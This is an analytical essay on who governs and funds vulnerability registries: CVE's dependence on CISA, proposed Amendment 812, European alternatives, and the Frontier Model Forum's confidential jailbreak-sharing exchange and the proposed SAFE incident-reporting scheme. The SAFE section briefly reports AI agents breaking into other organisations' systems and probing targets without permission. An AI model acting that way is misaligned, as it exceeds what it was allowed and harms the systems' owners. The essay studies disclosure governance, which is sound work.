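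If the sources are right, a repeat of April 2025 is much less likely, but the arrangement still depends on one agency and that agency's annual funding from Congress. Beardsley, writing in the summer, still described the funding as year to year. The Board is not a party to the new contract, so its members may not be able to see how long the money lasts or under what conditions CISA could withdraw it.

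### CISA's case for staying in charge

CISA wants to keep leading the programme. It argues that CVE is a public good that should be free to use and neutral between vendors, and that a government is well placed to look after it. This argument has some merit. A software company has a reason to keep its own flaws off the list or describe them mildly, while CISA sells no software and so lacks that incentive. Because taxpayers cover the cost, a small charity can use the list on the same terms as a bank.

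A government can have its own reasons to interfere with a vulnerability database. China's security ministry, for example, altered dates in that country's national database. Even a well-intentioned government may not provide enough resources. Starks (2026) notes in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that budget cuts at CISA have led some vulnerability experts to ask whether other organisations should take over its role.

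CISA has set out its plans for the CVE programme in two papers. The first, "Strategic Focus on CVE Quality for a Cyber Secure Future" (gHale, 2026, *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*), listed six lines of effort. The second, published on 23 September 2026, groups them into four dimensions of quality: governance, participation by the world's software makers, data infrastructure, and the content of the records. CISA says the programme has been in a "Growth Era" and should now enter a "Quality Era". Announcing the second paper, the CISA official Chris Butera said the agency had led CVE "for more than 25 years without fail", which is true only if April 2025, when the programme's funding nearly lapsed, does not count as a failure.

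Volume is the main reason for the change of emphasis. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. The year's total had already passed that forecast by mid-November. Flaws in AI systems add little to the total, but they compete with ordinary software flaws for the same staff and the Board's attention.

Experts who spoke to Starks liked the aims but doubted the plan. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said the paper was the basis for a future framework but fell short of being one. She pointed out that the programme could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but did not share the figures publicly. Brian Fox of Sonatype, which makes tools for managing open-source code, said he would believe in a Quality Era when he saw the improvement in the data. Condon's point is more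 awkward for CISA, because the agency puts transparent governance first among its four dimensions and could have published the existing figures with the paper.

### An independent foundation

On the day of the contract scare, several Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit to which they wanted to move the whole programme. Kent Landfield, a Foundation officer who also sat on the Board, said CVE was "too important to be vulnerable itself". The members had already been working on the idea for a year.

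In their letter, which The Record quotes at length, they raised concerns about the sustainability and neutrality of tying a list that the whole world relies on to "a single government sponsor". The scare had just illustrated the first concern. The second applies whether or not CISA has abused its position. A company in Brazil or India has no say in the US budget or in how CISA is run, but its scanners stop getting data on new flaws if either goes wrong. If the list had several funders, none of them could shut it down by withdrawing.

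Those funders might have a conflict of interest. Software vendors have the most money and the greatest interest in CVE, but it records flaws in their products. A foundation that drew most of its income from five vendors would depend on companies with thousands of products on the list, whereas the government it had depended on has none. Limits on each donor's share and a rule that donors have no say over records could reduce the risk. Having governments among the donors, possibly including the United States, would also help.

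The Foundation also cannot take over the CVE name unless MITRE, which holds the copyright and trademark, and, in effect, CISA agree. In April 2025 MITRE gave a polite, non-committal response, saying it would work with federal sponsors, the Board and the community on "continued financial and community support". CISA declined to comment. Without the name, the Foundation could only run a second, rival list of names, which CVE's founders had set out to avoid.

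### Amendment 812

A third option is to write CVE into law as a US government programme under CISA. Two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed this in June 2026 in an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee amendment no. 812).

CISA currently runs CVE by choice. Moira Bergen, a Democratic staff member of the House Homeland Security Committee, told a conference that the law authorises CISA to run the programme but doesn't require it to, which makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency to account, Nextgov/FCW reported. Under the amendment, CISA would breach a legal duty if it let CVE lapse as the result of an internal review.

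The amendment would also replace the Board. Beardsley, who warns readers that he is not a lawyer, went through the text:

| | Board in mid-2026 | Board under amendment 812 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 21 members and 3 liaisons | At most 15 members |
| Permanent seats | None fixed by law | Up to 7: CISA, NIST and designated Top-Level Roots |
| Other seats | The Board governs itself | The CISA Director appoints rotating members |
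| Terms | Open-ended | About half of the first rotating members serve three years, the rest five |
| Foreign governments | None | Eligible for rotating seats |
| Money | From CISA, year to year | From CISA, usable until spent, plus voluntary foreign funds |

The CISA Director would have a permanent seat on the Board and would choose its rotating members. A full Board would have at least eight of them, which is a majority. The text puts some limits on this power. The Director must consider recommendations from Congress, the Secretary of Commerce, industry, academia, non-profits and the defence community. At least five of the first members must come from the existing Board. A member can be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or a breach of the Board's bylaws.

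The new Board would write its own bylaws, so the Director's power to remove members over conflicts of interest would depend on how strict a rule the Board adopted. If the bylaws barred a vendor's employee from voting on a dispute over that vendor's product, for example, the Director could remove a member who broke that rule. The limits on the Director apply mainly to removal. A Director who wanted a compliant Board could largely get one by choosing its members carefully, and would only have to "consider" other people's suggestions.

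Beardsley sees both benefits and risks in giving the Board legal authority. The Board might finally be able to make the operator improve its data, and fixed terms would be good for the programme, even if some current members lost their seats. But the Board might also become very political, and an openly American CVE could push other countries to build their own systems and break up a naming scheme that took more than 25 years to establish. Beardsley notes, however, that other countries cooperate happily with NASA and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

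The amendment would let CISA keep any money Congress provides for CVE until the agency spends it, which protects the programme at the end of a financial year. It would not itself provide any money, so Congress would still have to vote the funds, and could vote too little. The amendment would also let CISA accept foreign contributions, which is a modest version of the Foundation's idea that leaves CISA in control of the account.

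The amendment does little to address AI flaws. It directs CISA and NIST to write a ten-year plan to modernise CVE and the National Vulnerability Database. Beardsley notes that this part barely addresses the many reports now coming from AI tools, and suggests that a ten-year plan is the wrong place for such problems. The text names experts in open-source software and industrial control systems, among others, for rotating seats. An AI specialist could presumably join as an academic or independent researcher, but Beardsley's list of categories has none specifically for AI specialists.

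### CISA's caution, and a bill without a vote

CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik told a panel at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August that defining the programme's importance in law seemed "very helpful", but that prescribing how to run it could make it "very restrictive and difficult". According to Government Executive, Cerkovnik's example was the pilot that lets AI companies number the flaws they find in other people's software. The programme may need people with AI expertise in its leadership, and a law that prescribes who may sit on the Board could make that harder.

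The example is fair, although Cerkovnik did not claim that amendment 812 would block the pilot. It also suits CISA, because a vague law would give the agency a firmer claim to the programme and leave it free to run CVE much as it does now. The constraints on the agency would come from the clauses on membership and removal. Congress could answer Cerkovnik's concern by reserving a few seats for whatever expertise the programme needs at the time.

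The House never voted on the amendment. On 29 June the Rules Committee approved a rule for debating the defence bill, and Beardsley says the rule included amendment 812. The next day the House rejected the rule, so the debate did not take place. Government Executive wrote in August that the committee had not selected the amendment for the floor, which kept it from a vote in July. Both accounts can be right if the committee dropped the amendment from a later rule.

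That left the final text, which negotiators combined from the two chambers' versions. The Senate's version did not mention CVE. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has whole divisions on forests, water projects and the State Department, which explains why sponsors would try to attach a measure on software flaws to a defence bill. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiators revived any of amendment 812, which remains a proposal until an enacted law contains it.

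### Europe's two answers

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) runs the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which opened in 2025. The database gives each record an EUVD number and links the record to CVE identifiers. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads ENISA's vulnerability services, stressed at Black Hat that the database relies on CVE and does not compete with it. European companies can look up flaws on a site that the US government cannot shut down, but the EUVD would lose its main source of shared identifiers if the CVE Program stopped assigning them.

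ENISA's other strategy is to gain influence inside CVE. It became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in November 2025, and has begun to bring European organisations under its supervision. Government Executive reports that ENISA now wants to become a Top-Level Root, like CISA and MITRE. Carvalho described a federated programme in which bodies in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would oversee the CNAs near them. In August, more than 100 of the roughly 530 CNAs were already European.

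Amendment 812 reserves permanent Board seats for designated Top-Level Roots, so under this plan ENISA could gain a permanent seat on a Board created by US law and largely appointed by a US official. That would give it more formal power over CVE than any foreign government agency has now. However, if CISA stopped paying, a European Top-Level Root could keep its own CNAs organised but would still need someone to run the central list.

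CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, started the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) in 2025 as a decentralised scheme. Each numbering authority receives its own number and can issue identifiers without requesting blocks of them from a central body. The identifier GCVE-1-2025-0001, for example, contains the authority's number (1, for CIRCL), the year and a serial number. The scheme reserves 0 for existing CVE records, so the Llama Stack vulnerability, CVE-2024-50050, becomes GCVE-0-2024-50050.

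Under this design, if one authority is lost, the others can continue. Somebody still has to keep the directory of authorities, but it is short, cheap to maintain and easy to copy. The authorities also set their own policies, which could be useful for AI flaws because an authority could assign numbers to universal jailbreaks without waiting for the CVE Board to agree on what an AI vulnerability is.

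That freedom is also the main objection to GCVE. Two authorities can give the same jailbreak different identifiers, and one may count fifty variants as a single flaw while the other counts fifty. If five authorities each number it and nobody links the entries, a defender has to establish four links to be sure that all five identifiers refer to the same flaw. Beardsley fears this sort of "re-Balkanizing" of vulnerability names. Reserving 0 for CVE prevents it for flaws that already have a CVE identifier, but not for flaws that CVE has refused, where people would most want an alternative.

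For now, fragmentation is mostly a risk. The EUVD uses CVE identifiers, GCVE accommodates them, and ENISA is seeking a bigger role in the existing programme. Cerkovnik encouraged this at Black Hat and called CVE "a global program and not just a U.S.-centric program". Europe has so far built a fallback without leaving CVE, though another scare over the programme's contract might change that.

### What NIST's cut means for AI libraries

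The organisation that pays for a database influences what its records contain. As of April 2026, NIST no longer enriches every record in its National Vulnerability Database. It prioritises flaws that CISA lists as already exploited, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order classes as critical.

If NIST can analyse only some of the records, these are sensible priorities for a US agency. They are less suitable for a list used worldwide, because two of the three groups reflect what the US government runs or has declared critical.

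A library for serving language models can easily fall outside all three groups. It may be only two or three years old. Attackers may not yet be exploiting a flaw in it, or nobody may have noticed that they are. A federal agency may well run the library unknowingly, inside a chatbot bought from a contractor. The agency's inventory would then probably list the chatbot but not the library.

The CNA need not give a severity score for the hypothetical memory bug in such a library. If NIST then adds nothing, a person can still work out what to do from the record, but a scanner may not be able to, because scanners match records to installed software using machine-readable product identifiers, which NIST's analysts used to supply. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on such identifiers, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records lack one, and called this the programme's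 most important problem. Alrich thinks CISA's Quality Era paper will not affect it.

The missing data matter more as the number of flaws grows. In June CISA ordered federal agencies to base their patching deadlines on several factors, so that they fix the most dangerous flaws within days and may leave some minor ones until a major upgrade. Cerkovnik said at Black Hat that "not all vulnerabilities matter", but defenders need a score, a list of affected versions and some evidence of attacks to tell which ones do. Federal agencies will still get much of this from NIST for the software they are known to use. A start-up that serves a model with an obscure library needs the same data, but its software is a lower priority for NIST.

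Other organisations fill part of the gap. CISA has its own enrichment project, Vulnrichment, and the CVE Program encourages CNAs to supply the data themselves, with what Beardsley calls "various levels of success". Many security companies also produce ratings. For an AI library, the CNA is often the company or project that maintains it, so when NIST does less, the maintainer's own description can be the only free one. Amendment 812 would make enrichment part of CVE's formal mission and have CISA and NIST plan for it together, but Congress would still have to pay for the analysts.

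## How member-funded exchanges are governed

In a member-funded exchange, the companies whose products have the flaws also fund and govern the exchange and decide what goes into it. The best-developed exchange for AI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies compete for many of the same customers, so they need an incentive to share information with each other.

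### Six members, six board seats

Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Four work in policy or in public or global affairs, including Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. None of the six has a title that suggests they run a security team, although the companies' technical teams share the information.

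In its 2023 launch announcement, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds. In a 2024 version of *Our mission*, it still promised a global advisory board that would include people from academia and civil society. The current version doesn't mention one, and neither does the annual report. Unless the Forum has an unannounced advisory board, nobody outside the six companies has a formal say.

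Members' fees fund the Forum. Its annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If fees were the only revenue and all six companies paid the same, each paid about $500,000 in 2025. That is very little for companies of this size, so the other five could easily replace the money if one left. This makes the exchange's funding more secure than that of CVE, which depends on a single sponsor, CISA. But the Forum's funders have a potential conflict of interest because all six have models that can be jailbroken, while CISA has no products on the CVE list.

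To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. These criteria exclude a bank that relies on frontier models and a research group that is good at breaking them.

### What the March 2025 agreement covers

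The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement with its members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members signed. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks and poisoned training data are examples.
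- *Threats* are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and include information about who is attacking and how.
- *Capabilities of concern* are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

The agreement covers only information unique to frontier AI. An ordinary bug in the software that serves a model, like the one in Llama Stack, probably falls outside the agreement and belongs on the CVE list. A capability of concern does not belong on that list, because the model may be working as its developer built it to.

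The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's jailbreak to test its own model or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use a report about a rival's dangerous new capability to build a more capable product. This restriction must be hard to enforce, since engineers who have read the report will still remember it when they work on products.

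Sharing is voluntary. Meserole (2026) called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a House subcommittee in June. The Forum has announced no deadline for sharing a flaw and no penalty for withholding one.

If an outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak to Anthropic, Anthropic can choose whether to share it with the other five companies through the exchange. If it fixes its own model and tells nobody, the researcher has to contact the others separately. In either case, developers outside the Forum, such as DeepSeek or Mistral, have no right to be told.

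### What the Forum has published about results

Frontier Model Forum members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The repositories are probably the most useful of these. They resemble the disclosure datasets that Bieringer and colleagues proposed, except that only members can use them.

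The Forum also used shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

Next, the Forum wants to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build separate channels with governments. It also plans to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May, it repeated the plan to expand but named no company that had joined.

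The Frontier Model Forum does not publish the text of the agreement, the number of items shared, how many of the six companies contribute, or how long they take to fix what they receive. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public updates between March 2025 and May 2026, and none gives a count. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether the exchange handles a jailbreak every day or a few a year, or whether one company supplies nearly everything.

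The claim of concrete improvements is still plausible, because a company that receives a working jailbreak can test it within minutes and has a strong incentive to block it. But the claim comes from an organisation that the companies fund and govern, and outsiders cannot check it.

### Why competitors share at all

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents an economic model of firms that each spend money on security and can also learn from each other's spending. In the model, sharing information lowers each firm's cost of reaching the level of security it would have chosen alone. Each firm then spends less, though security still improves under some conditions.

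A firm does better by receiving other firms' information and keeping its own than by sharing in return. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without some incentive to contribute, firms will try to free-ride, which leads to too little investment in security.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models sharing between firms whose products compete. In this model, close competitors gain most from sharing, because better security increases demand for both firms' products and eases the pressure to cut prices. Larger firms also benefit more than smaller ones. On this account, six large companies with similar products are good candidates for an exchange.

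In the earlier model, a firm that receives information cuts its own security budget, whereas in the later one, a firm that shares more also invests more in security because sharing and investment reinforce each other. The Forum's published updates don't settle whether an AI developer that receives its rivals' jailbreaks would shrink its own red team, the staff who attack its AI systems to find weaknesses.

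### An example with six firms

Suppose six firms each find one new universal jailbreak every quarter. Sharing it costs the finder $200,000 in staff time, risk of leaks and help to rivals, and saves each of the other five firms $100,000. These figures are invented, but Gordon and colleagues worried about incentives with this structure.

| What one firm does | If the other five share | If nobody else shares |
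|---|---|---|
| Shares its jailbreak | Gains $300,000 (5 × $100,000 − $200,000) | Loses $200,000 |
| Keeps it secret | Gains $500,000 | Gains nothing |

Whatever the others do, the firm is $200,000 better off if it keeps its jailbreak secret. If all six firms reason this way, the exchange stays empty and each misses out on $300,000 a quarter.

A flat membership fee pays for staff and servers but doesn't give firms any more reason to share. If every firm pays $100,000 a quarter, a firm that shares ends up with $200,000 and one that doesn't ends up with $400,000, the same $200,000 gap as without the fee. A refundable fee works better. Suppose the exchange charges $350,000 and returns $250,000 to every firm that contributes a genuine jailbreak. A contributor still ends up with $200,000, but a firm that holds back gets only $150,000. In general, the refund has to be larger than the amount a firm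 loses by sharing, which is $200,000 in this example.

The exchange could instead give reports only to firms that contribute. Sharing then becomes the better choice, provided enough other firms share too. A firm breaks even if two others contribute and loses $100,000 if only one does. The exchange therefore needs four contributors before any of them makes a profit, which makes it hard to start with one or two volunteers. It probably helped that all the Forum's members signed the agreement together.

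Under both schemes, a firm can contribute an old jailbreak that everyone already knows and withhold a valuable one. If the old one costs $20,000 to write up, the firm gains $480,000 under the contributors-only rule, compared with $300,000 if it shared the valuable one. Someone therefore has to judge whether each contribution is real and useful.

The firms will also meet again next quarter, which may matter more than any fee. Suppose a firm values a benefit next quarter at 95% of the same benefit today. If it always shares, its future in the exchange is worth $300,000 ÷ 0.05, or $6 million. If it always withholds, and faces a 4% risk each quarter that the others find out and expel it, its future is worth $500,000 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about $5.7 million. A patient firm therefore does better by sharing, even when the chance of expulsion is small.

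It is unclear whether a 4% chance is realistic. Two firms will sometimes find the same jailbreak, and the second may notice that the first firm's model has been blocking it for months. Expulsion is less plausible. A firm that contributes nothing does the others no harm in this example, so they gain little by expelling it, and an exchange for frontier developers would look odd without one of the largest. A company that expects to win the AI race within two years may also care much less about future quarters than the example assumes.

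The example leaves out everyone who isn't a member. If a jailbreak helps a criminal to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the damage. If sharing a report costs $600,000 and saves the other five firms $500,000 in total, the members maximise their joint profits by keeping it secret, even if sharing it would prevent $2 million of damage to other people. Gal-Or and Ghose distinguish between an exchange that maximises the industry's profits and one that maximises social welfare. A board made up entirely of members has a financial reason to run the first kind.

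### Antitrust, and a law that keeps expiring

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sending a rival the text of a jailbreak is unlikely to violate this law, but the companies' later discussions could lead to an agreement that does. If six developers agreed to hold back their next models until all of them had fixed a flaw, a court might view the agreement as either a safety measure or a pact among competitors to delay their products.

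In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement to reassure companies that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. The Forum's limits on permitted use help keep its exchange within that description.

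The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law. It also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing itself and exempts information they give the federal government under the Act from public-records requests. It doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the underlying flaw or allow competitors to discuss prices or future competitive plans.

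It is unclear how much of this applies to jailbreaks. The Act defines a threat indicator partly in terms of defeating a security control, and a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent protects none of these. CVE's definition of a vulnerability raises the same difficulty, but a wrong guess about whether the Act applies could lead to a lawsuit. A jailbreak that lets an attacker steal data through an AI agent fits the Act easily, but a report that a new model is unexpectedly good at virology doesn't seem to fit at all.

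The Act also needs periodic renewal. It lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until the end of January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Any further extension is unconfirmed. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection. Without the Act, sharing is still legal, but companies lose their statutory defence and have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, the 2014 statement and their own contracts.

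In June 2026, while the extension was still in force, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The request suggests that the Act had not settled this for AI developers. Export controls are probably relevant because the member companies have staff in several countries, and sharing technical details about a model can count as an export. Meserole also asked when information a company volunteers to an agency might become public.

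### SAFE: a duty to report, on paper

In August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would work differently from the Forum's exchange. SAFE would collect incidents and near misses, whereas the Forum's exchange also covers flaws that have harmed nobody. SAFE's members would have a duty to report.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would require members to report any incident in which an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would have to report even incidents caused by an honest mistake, such as staff taking a real system for a simulated one. They would also have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's actions and the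 credentials it used.

The draft also sets deadlines. A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and notify customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where security, legal and investigative constraints allow, and report on its fixes within 90 days. These terms are much stricter than anything the Forum has announced.

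SAFE would also have a broader membership. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists model developers, companies that deploy AI, their customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and cloud and tool providers. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation says SAFE's governance should be independent and represent all these groups, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings.

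That is a good principle, but it leaves out most of what a charter would have to settle. The Linux Foundation's announcement doesn't specify the number of seats, the voting rule, the procedure for a member with a conflict of interest, or the source of funding. If SAFE charged fees, large vendors would presumably pay most of them, and a formally independent board might still worry about losing its biggest contributors.

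Most of the largest AI developers are missing from the Alliance. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent when the Alliance launched in July. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral were members in September, but OpenAI and Anthropic still were not. Microsoft also belongs to the Forum.

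This gap matters because models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused the break-ins that prompted the proposal. Hugging Face, one of the victims, helped draft it with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat. If a similar break-in happened under SAFE with its current members, Hugging Face could report it from its own logs, but OpenAI would have no duty to share its records of what the model did and why.

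Companies might also hesitate to join because, Axios reports, the draft contains no formal safe harbour, a rule that shields those who disclose from punishment. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a TinyFish newsletter article, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". If a company preserves every prompt and log for SAFE, those records may therefore become evidence in a lawsuit against it.

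SAFE's supporters compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others confidentially report errors and near misses. NASA holds the reports and removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA's role or the waiver. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that runs it and has access to everything it does, is like a flight recorder. But flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which are separate from NASA's system, and investigators have legal powers to obtain them. NASA's system depends on voluntary reports. SAFE would ask companies to volunteer evidence as full as a flight recorder's, without the protection that makes pilots willing to report.

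Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. However, NVIDIA helped write the draft, and the companies with the most to lose from it had not joined the Alliance.

Progress since August has been mainly organisational. On 2 September the whole Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects and describes its governance as neutral. The Alliance was still inviting comments on the SAFE draft at that point. It is unconfirmed whether the working group has adopted a final version or received its first report.

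### MITRE's community and the proposed AI-ISAC

MITRE, which also operates CVE, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024 with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone may submit an incident through a web form. MITRE then considers admitting the submitting organisation to a trusted community, whose members receive protected and anonymised data on incidents elsewhere.

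The scheme therefore rewards contributors with access, like the contributors-only rule in the example, although a submission doesn't guarantee membership. Its custodian, MITRE, doesn't sell AI models, and a bank can tell it that someone manipulated the bank's chatbot without directly telling a competitor or the chatbot's developer. The drawback is that reports don't go directly to the people who can fix the model. Anonymised data may warn other banks about an attack, but a developer usually needs to know which model and version were involved.

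An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets companies in one industry exchange security warnings. The US government began encouraging industries to form ISACs in 1998, and members' fees fund many of them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The plan did not specify a board, budget or opening date, leaving the AI-ISAC's governance unsettled.

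An AI-ISAC of this kind would mainly serve organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and power companies. These organisations want to learn about flaws quickly and have little reason to hide flaws in someone else's model. Including them would change the incentives, especially if they had votes on a governing board. Developers might respond by sharing less, since a hospital that learns about an unfixed jailbreak may cancel its contract.

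Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels", because building on trusted relationships is faster. The Forum runs one of these channels, so it would benefit if Congress followed this advice. The argument is sound but limited. An exchange is of little use until several firms contribute, but strengthening a channel between six developers doesn't by itself help hospitals, which aren't allowed to join.

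### Secrecy and control

The best reason for confidentiality is that anyone who reads a jailbreak can use it at once, often before the developer has a complete fix. Companies also share less when sharing could harm them. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

For the same reason, the brief warns against exchanges in which taking part triggers a duty to report to the authorities. In slides for a NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum states that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. A regulator that wants to know about serious events therefore needs its own reporting channel, separate from the exchange.

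These arguments justify keeping the jailbreaks secret, but not the statistics. The Forum could publish the number of items shared each quarter, the number of companies that contributed and the median time to a fix without helping attackers. With only six members, some figures might expose one company. If the Forum published that the slowest fix took nine months, journalists would try to find out whose it was. Medians and yearly totals would avoid most of that problem, and the Forum could have an outside auditor confirm them.

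Keeping the text of the agreement secret is even harder to justify. The text contains rules and presumably doesn't describe any flaws in AI systems, and the Forum has already published the categories of information and the permitted uses.

A more serious objection than missing figures is that the companies that are reported on also control the exchange, and they could all want to hide the same flaw. Ordinarily, a vendor that wants to hide a flaw has competitors who would be glad to expose it. But suppose a universal jailbreak works on the models of all six companies that make up the board, and none of them can fix it cheaply. All six would then prefer that nobody heard of it. No board member would have an interest in warning a hospital that uses one of the models, and the agreement's confidentiality might prevent a dissenting company from doing so alone. There is no evidence that this has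 happened, but the Forum's governance offers no visible protection against it, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it did happen.

Defenders of the exchange can argue that it must include developers and keep their trust to be useful, because only developers can fix the models. They can add that an outside researcher who finds the same jailbreak can still publish it or report it to the CERT Coordination Center, even if the Forum's members object. This second argument is strong if researchers are free to look for flaws and discuss them. But independent evaluators of AI lack legal protection, as Longpre and Appel argue. Until developers grant that protection, researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued, which makes them a weak check on six large companies.

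Longpre and Appel also recommend a central organisation to triage flaws and coordinate among everyone affected. It could pass outside reports to developers, while the developers kept a private exchange for flaws they find themselves. A less ambitious change would be to add two or three outsiders to the Forum's board. They would be bound by the same confidentiality as the other members, but would have access to the records and the right to publish a yearly opinion on whether the exchange is working. They wouldn't need to publish any jailbreaks. At its launch in 2023, the Forum promised to bring in outsiders, though only as advisers.

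## Who decides whether a flaw is real and how severe it is

A registry with a well-chosen board and secure funding can still treat a flaw unfairly, because someone has to decide whether each reported flaw counts and how severe it is. For ordinary software, the vendor often makes both judgments first, but outsiders can dispute them publicly. For jailbreaks, the model's developer usually makes both, and an outsider who disagrees has no established way to appeal.

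### Vendors that judge their own products

A software vendor that is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products has reasons to refuse to assign an identifier to a flaw. Its customers have to install a patch for each flaw identified, and its competitors can mention the flaw to buyers. If the vendor does assign an identifier, it also writes the description and can choose the severity score.

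The best argument for this arrangement is that vendors know the code. In August 2023 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, found that someone had obtained a CVE identifier for an old curl bug without telling the project. The bug could make curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. NIST rated it 9.8 out of 10, a score typical of flaws that let a stranger take over a machine. After Stenberg protested, NIST cut the score to 3.3. A few months later curl became a CNA, which let it assess such reports first.

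A Root can overrule a vendor's refusal once the flaw is public, and anyone may dispute a published description that understates the flaw.

Vendors face weaker checks on severity. The listed grounds for a dispute don't include a low score. The main restraint is that others can publish their own scores. NIST can add one beside the vendor's, though it now analyses only priority records. CISA adds its assessments in a part of the record that the vendor doesn't control.

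The CVE Board can also revoke a vendor's CNA status, but that would be a drastic response to a few lenient scores. The CNA of last resort might then have to assign CVE IDs to all the flaws in that vendor's products, which it knows much less well than the vendor does.

### The same bug at 7.5 and 9.8

Most severity scores for software flaws come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns an analyst's answers to a set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. The analyst records whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, and whether it needs an account or help from a user. The analyst then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

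The invented memory bug in the model-serving library shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. Under CVSS version 3.1, an easy remote attack that needs no account and only crashes the server scores 7.5, or "high". If the attacker can also take full control, the score is 9.8, or "critical". Until someone proves that the bug lets an attacker run code, the vendor can honestly score it 7.5 while a cautious outsider scores it 9.8.

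In 2023 the security company VulnCheck examined about 120,000 CVE records with CVSS version 3 scores. Almost 25,000 had two scores, one from NIST and one from the vendor, and the scores differed in about 14,000 of those cases, or 56%. Microsoft rated one bug that could crash a Windows directory service at 7.5, while NIST rated it at 9.1.

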